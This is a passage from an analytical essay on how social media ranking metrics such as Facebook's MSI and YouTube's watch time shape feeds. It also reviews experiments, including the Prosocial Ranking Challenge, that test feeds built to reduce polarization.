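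Facebook's staff proposed fixes, including reducing the use of "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a person's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Reducing this for political and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

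That sentence illustrates Goodhart's law. Two years after introducing MSI as a proxy for people's well-being, Facebook was judging a proposal to reduce falsehoods by whether it would lower MSI.

Facebook disputed the Journal's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking and inventing motives. He argued that turning down a researcher's idea is different from ignoring the research, since the drawbacks of some fixes outweigh their benefits. Zuckerberg's message to staff in October 2021, which circulated as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, defended MSI directly. He argued that it made no sense to accuse Facebook of promoting anger for profit, because the company had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the platform, and because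 advertisers don't want to appear beside angry content.

This fairly answers the charge that Facebook wanted an angrier feed, but Goodhart's law can apply without anyone wanting one. The sacrifice was also smaller than it sounds. Time on the platform fell, but by 2019 an internal note credited MSI with increases in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. Earlier in 2021, Facebook had told the Senate in writing that its evaluations did "not turn on any single goal or metric", and that it would not count a change as successful if it raised both engagement and problematic content (Facebook, 2021). Zuckerberg's reported condition for Stepanov's fix is hard to reconcile with those answers.

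### YouTube's half a percent

YouTube changed its measure more than once. It ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it added watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, had argued for "Watch time, and only watch time", because he believed viewers are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. Stray was sceptical, citing research on television in which people with poor self-control watched more than they thought best.

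In 2015 YouTube began surveying users about how satisfied they were with particular recommendations. It also stopped recommending "trashy" tabloid videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a picture of a baby in a pot on the stove. After three weeks this had reduced watch time by 0.5 percent, a real loss at a company whose engineers were hunting for gains as small as 0.2 percent. By three months, watch time had recovered and then increased.

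The story comes from Goodrow, who had an interest in presenting it favorably. But Facebook saw something similar when it removed many of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues say that pre-launch experiments usually last one to two weeks, which is long enough to detect the initial drop in activity from such a rule but too short to detect the later increase.

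YouTube's approach also looks harder to game than MSI. Anyone can provoke comments, but a platform can survey a random sample of viewers, so a creator's fans can't flood the survey. A creator could still learn to make videos that people rate highly and later regret. Whether this happened is unknown, because YouTube, like Facebook, had not published results when Stray wrote. YouTube also had not explained which aspects of well-being "satisfaction" was supposed to capture.

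### Would Stray's process have helped?

Stray's answer to these problems is to treat the choice of a measure as a continuing process. The 2020 paper and Stray's post for the Partnership on AI from the same year set it out in slightly different steps, which combine roughly as follows:

1. Identify the people affected and choose a well-being measure with them.
2. Define a proxy that the company can actually collect.
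3. Judge the product team by it, and build it into the algorithm if that helps.
4. Evaluate what happens to people, and publish the results.
5. Keep changing the measure as people adapt to it and the world changes.

Facebook did more of this than Stray could have known. It managed by a proxy measure and did extensive internal evaluation, but it skipped the consultation and publishing, and revised the measure only selectively.

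Facebook might have caught some of these problems by consulting people beforehand. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts told Metz that people in Myanmar treat Facebook more as a news service than as a place for friends. Burmese users could have told the company this before it built its feed around friendship. Parties and publishers could have described what they would do to get comments. But Facebook would have had to act on what it heard, and it had already surveyed people about reshares and then rewarded reshares anyway.

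Facebook revised MSI quickly when it hurt the company's own numbers. In April 2018, three months after the launch, Facebook found that MSI was reducing its daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it was using a mixture of MSI and more video in 11 countries. By contrast, the "angry" reaction still counted as much as any other reaction in December 2019, and Facebook didn't decide to reduce its weight to zero until the second half of 2020. The company made other repairs too, and the internal notes that Gizmodo released include a plan to stop counting bullying and spammy comments toward MSI.

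Publishing the results seems the most likely of the missing steps to have made a difference, because Facebook evidently cared what outsiders thought. When employees were deciding whether an angry reaction should count for 0 or 0.5, they asked the communications staff which was "more externally defendable". In August 2021, after months of criticism over the Capitol riot, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Outsiders would have had more to criticize in 2019 if they had seen the Polish report.

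A good objection to this, from Zuckerberg's message, is that if people attack a company for what its research finds, other companies learn that it is safer not to do the research. A voluntary process doesn't really solve this problem, because the companies that follow it give critics evidence to use against them, while their rivals collect none.

Stray's third step, managing by a measure, also carries a risk. It gives the measure influence inside a company, which makes the measure harder to change when it stops working. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, recommend using a slate of metrics, which helps only if no single metric is enough to block a change. Manheim and Garrabrant expect Goodhart's law to matter especially for AI because stronger optimization makes the effects worse. Stray found it reassuring that staff are free to change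 the objective. Facebook's staff had that freedom, but changing MSI meant changing the goal their own chief executive had given them.

### The charge of paternalism

Even a measure that works can be objectionable. Stray warned of "technocratic and paternalistic traps" in optimizing for well-being, however good the intentions, and MSI is easy to criticize on those grounds. People were watching a lot of video on Facebook, and the company decided they would be better off talking to their friends. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies.

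Stray's main reply is that leaving the system alone is also a decision. That is true, but it only shows that somebody has to choose, not that Facebook has the right to choose for everyone.

Stray considers it essential to give users control over their own feeds, but gives two reasons why this can't be enough. First, most people leave the settings alone, so the company still has to pick good defaults. Second, choices that suit each person can turn out badly for everyone. For instance, a voter may enjoy seeing the other party attacked but dislike the campaigns that result when every party caters to that taste.

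Stray wants the people affected to choose the measure together. The food donation service with the jointly designed algorithm went quite far in this direction. Researchers modelled each group's preferences and used the models to cast ranked-choice votes on every delivery. This is practical when everyone can agree on who the groups are. But on a platform with billions of users, deciding who counts as a group is a large part of the power that Stray wants to share.

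The usual defense of paternalism is that it makes people better off. Facebook's survey found no sign that MSI had done so, and the public learned this only from leaked documents.

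## Do feeds built differently serve people better, and at what cost?

The least paternalistic way to improve a feed is to let each user adjust their own. In "Beyond Engagement", Stray asked for controls that do more than hide a single post, such as a setting for how much a news source's credibility counts. But workshop participants who ran recommenders said only 1 or 2 percent of their users ever adjusted a control. Stray thought poor design might be one reason, since it isn't obvious what "see less often" on Twitter will do. He suggested showing people which posts would appear or disappear as they move a control.

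Better design does seem to help. Cunningham and colleagues mention a platform that got up to ten times as many people to use its controls. But ten times 1 percent is still only 10 percent, so the default settings decide what most people see. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on, and 35 percent left them hidden when they had to turn it off, so the default decided the outcome for about a third of users. The other 65 percent must have changed the setting, which is far more than 1 or 2 percent. People apparently use a control when the default annoys them enough, though a post that the ranking left out is harder to notice than a missing like count.

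A few people's choices can also improve everyone else's feed. Facebook used clicks on the "X" that dismisses a post to help predict which posts other people would dislike. Ranking posts with these predictions raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 percent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent.

Even if user controls were popular, they would not resolve Stray's other worry, that choices which suit each person can turn out badly for everyone. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from people's stated wishes gives this some support, because it kept posts attacking the other side. A politician whose followers all had such a feed would lose nothing by attacking the other party. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking systems in general, that local optimization can harm the whole.

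### Ten good posts, one poor feed

Stray also wanted recommenders to choose whole feeds instead of scoring items one at a time. In another invented example, a news app has ten stories about Donald Trump that each score 0.90, and ten stories on ten other subjects that each score 0.60. An item-by-item ranker shows the ten Trump stories. But readers usually get less out of each further story on the same subject. If every repeat is worth half as much as the one before, the ten Trump stories are worth

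0.90 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 1.80

while one Trump story and nine of the others are worth

0.90 + (9 × 0.60) = 6.30

More accurate item scores wouldn't fix this, because 0.90 is the right score for a reader who sees only that story.

A platform can't score every possible feed, since there are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten posts out of a thousand. But it can fill the slots one by one and mark down any post that repeats a subject already in the feed. Some platforms have diversity rules like this. Stray complained that the models can't learn the right mix because engineers train them on feedback about single items. The right mix also varies, and on election night plenty of people might want all ten posts to be about Trump.

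### Feeds from other makers

If no single mix suits everyone, people could choose among feeds from makers they trust, like the BBC. On the big platforms, the usual alternative to the company's algorithm is a chronological list. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to mostly chronological feeds for three months. On Facebook, these users spent 20 percent less time on the platform, and the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent. On Instagram, time fell by 10 percent and the share from untrustworthy sources rose by 20 percent. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that the opposite change, moving people from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one for seven weeks, increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction.

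Bluesky, a smaller network, comes closer to what Stray had in mind, because its open design lets outsiders build feeds for its users.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025), a policy report with Stray among its 16 authors, argues that today's feeds and chronological ones are not the only options. Under its proposals, platforms would offer several recommenders, at least one optimized for long-term value to the user. Minors would get that kind by default, or a non-personalized one if the platform doesn't know enough about what is good for them. Platforms would also run holdout experiments of 12 months or longer, publish the results and submit them to independent auditors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which published the report, also recommends requiring platforms to disclose their ranking weights and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. Such a rule would have made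 Facebook's point system for MSI public in 2018.

A platform could apparently meet the first demand with feeds it built itself, so the BBC might still need the platform's permission. The report also says that platforms must honor the preferences users set. This is worth stating because *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018), a study on Stray's reading list, found that people appreciate controls even when the controls don't work. The Council on Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* reports that a model law from the institute includes the same duty to honor users' preferences.

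### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Requiring platforms to offer other feeds makes sense only if those feeds do some good. The largest independent test so far began as a contest, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which received 21 proposals for ranking algorithms. Judges picked eight finalists, and three of the contest's algorithms went into the experiment. Stray and colleagues chose two more, which used software and some funding from Google's Jigsaw unit.

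Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first posts in their Facebook, Reddit or X feed (50 on X, for example) to the researchers' server. The server changed the feed and sent it back within about half a second. The control group's posts made the same trip and came back unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay. The five algorithms worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The team dropped a seventh, nuance, because the software was mostly measuring the length of comments.
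- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but took off points for things like insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with ideologically surprising posts. One example was that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
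- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15 percent of the feed.

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and about 17,000 installed the extension. The sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025, but people with the new feeds dropped out at about the same rate as the control group.

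People had the new feeds for roughly three to four months by the last survey, although the paper describes the experiment as six months long, from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of the algorithms started on 6 September and the other three in October.

Across all five, the researchers' index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines people's warmth toward each party with how comfortable they are having friends from it. On the 100-point warmth scale, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party averaged about 40 points and shrank by 1.5. That drop equals about two and a half years of the recent rise in the US, but on its own it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. About half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which doesn't quite fit the term "prosocial".

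The feeds had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Their reported experience on the platforms got worse by 0.038 standard deviations, as measured by questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively.

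The algorithms had these separate effects, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5 percent level:

| Algorithm | Polarization (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Active time, three platforms (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
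| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |

Feeds with greater benefits didn't always have greater drawbacks. Diverse Approval reduced time spent the most and polarization the least. Add News reduced polarization the most, but people liked the result least, and it didn't teach them any more about the news. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be unpleasant, and that the added posts may have displaced ones from accounts people follow and value. The second explanation doesn't fit Diverse Approval very well, since that feed also replaced posts but hardly changed people's experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the best overall results of the five, although the experiment was too small to show that it is better than the others.

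### Ten outcomes, one correction missing

The team registered ten primary outcomes in advance. Testing ten independent outcomes at the 5 percent level gives about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive, even if the treatment has no effect. Researchers often correct for this, most simply by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5 percent. No such correction appears in the paper, its supplement, or the public part of the registration, filed under Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

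The fall in polarization is 2.25 times its standard error, for a p-value of about 0.02, so it would fail the stricter test. The slightly worse user experience with the new feeds has a p-value of about 0.002, so it would pass and is the experiment's best-supported survey finding by this standard.

That is probably too harsh. Four of the five algorithms were meant to reduce polarization, so polarization wasn't just one outcome among ten. All five estimates also point the same way, although this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a control group. The result is believable but could easily have gone the other way with a different sample.

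### "Without sacrificing engagement"

With the new feeds, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X, although the paper's subtitle says the feeds reduced polarization "without sacrificing engagement". In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, and guesses that it rose on X because the platform's algorithm had become so infuriating that people found the new feeds a relief. Stray admits in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team doesn't know why it rose there.

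The registered plan was to add up the time on all three platforms. By that measure people spent 0.19 minutes a day less, about 2 percent, which isn't significant at the usual level. This is the best support for the subtitle, but no company owns Facebook, Reddit and X together, so X's gain would do little to offset Facebook's loss for Meta. That loss was about 7 percent of the time participants spent on Facebook on their computers, and YouTube's engineers had worried about a loss of half a percent.

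The platform figures also seem to describe two algorithms rather than five. The supplement gives a separate estimate for the two bridging algorithms, and on every platform it matches the five-algorithm figure to within a thousandth of a minute, although the other three algorithms had different effects. The statistical model for time is the likely cause. It compares people with the same start date, and most of the control group had a September one, which left almost nobody to compare with the algorithms that began in October. A plain average of the five separate results is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Diverse Approval actually cut time on X by half a minute, which is awkward for Stafford's guess. (The polarization result comes from a simpler model without this problem.)

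The body of the paper makes a more careful claim, that the effects on engagement were small and sometimes positive. It also argues that platforms may be able to make some social improvements without losing business. X's result supports this, at least for the bridging algorithms.

Stray and colleagues give three reasons to expect larger effects on polarization if a platform adopted such a ranking:

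1. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.
2. Less polarized people share less polarizing material, so their friends would benefit too.
3. Politicians and journalists would change what they post to suit the new ranking.

The first is hard to dispute, since someone could join the study while doing 70 percent of their browsing on a phone. The third has some support, since publishers and parties did change what they posted under MSI. But MSI is also a reason for caution, because once compassion and curiosity earned posts a higher place, people would learn to write posts that the software scored as compassionate and curious.

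### Two other experiments

Earlier attempts to reduce polarization by changing feeds had mostly failed. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta tried chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources, and none of these had a measurable effect on polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in Science) tested the effect of showing people less or more hostile political content. The study followed 1,256 X users for ten days, the last seven with altered feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, and a browser extension moved posts with at least four of them far down the feed. People with these feeds ended up 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than the control group.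 In a parallel experiment that added such posts, people became 2.5 points colder.

Stray and colleagues see their 1.5 points and Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 as the start of a replicable line of research. But Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap in warmth between the two parties. About half of the narrowing came from cooler feelings toward people's own party, so warmth toward the other party probably rose by less than a point. That rise came after months rather than a week, though, and the participants, unlike Piccardi's, hadn't agreed to use X every day.

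The first version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper reported no significant change in engagement. In the published version, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder. They engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see, according to ScienceBlog. Another experiment that pushed hostile posts down on X increased the time people spent there, and nobody has explained the difference.

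William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built entire feeds on Bluesky instead of altering someone else's. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third limited toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters while favoring constructive ones.

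Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, but it didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. People with the third feed saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

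This is the most encouraging result on user experience, but the researchers compared the third feed with an engagement algorithm they had written themselves. Facebook has spent years tuning its algorithm to keep users coming back, so it would be harder to beat. Bluesky's users also lean left, as did the participants in Stray's experiment, 62 percent of whom were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

### Who decided that polarization should fall?

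Someone could reasonably object that partisans are sometimes right to dislike each other, and that algorithms shouldn't be used to make them friendlier. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not eliminate conflict or enforce consensus. They take this aim from conflict resolution and from theories of democracy that treat disagreement as healthy. They also acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization leads to undemocratic attitudes or violence.

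This describes the goal well but leaves open who should choose it. In the experiment, academics judged the contest and chose the measures. The participants agreed to "small changes" in what they saw without learning what the changes were for. Support for political violence, the measure closest to destructive conflict, didn't change. It also isn't clear how many people would have volunteered to feel less warmly toward their own party.

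Letting people choose their feed would avoid much of this. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps pick or create prosocial feeds, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Anyone who picks such a feed has agreed to it, as Facebook's users never did with MSI. But the people who pick these feeds may be the ones who need them least, and unless a great many people use them, politicians will have little reason to change what they post.
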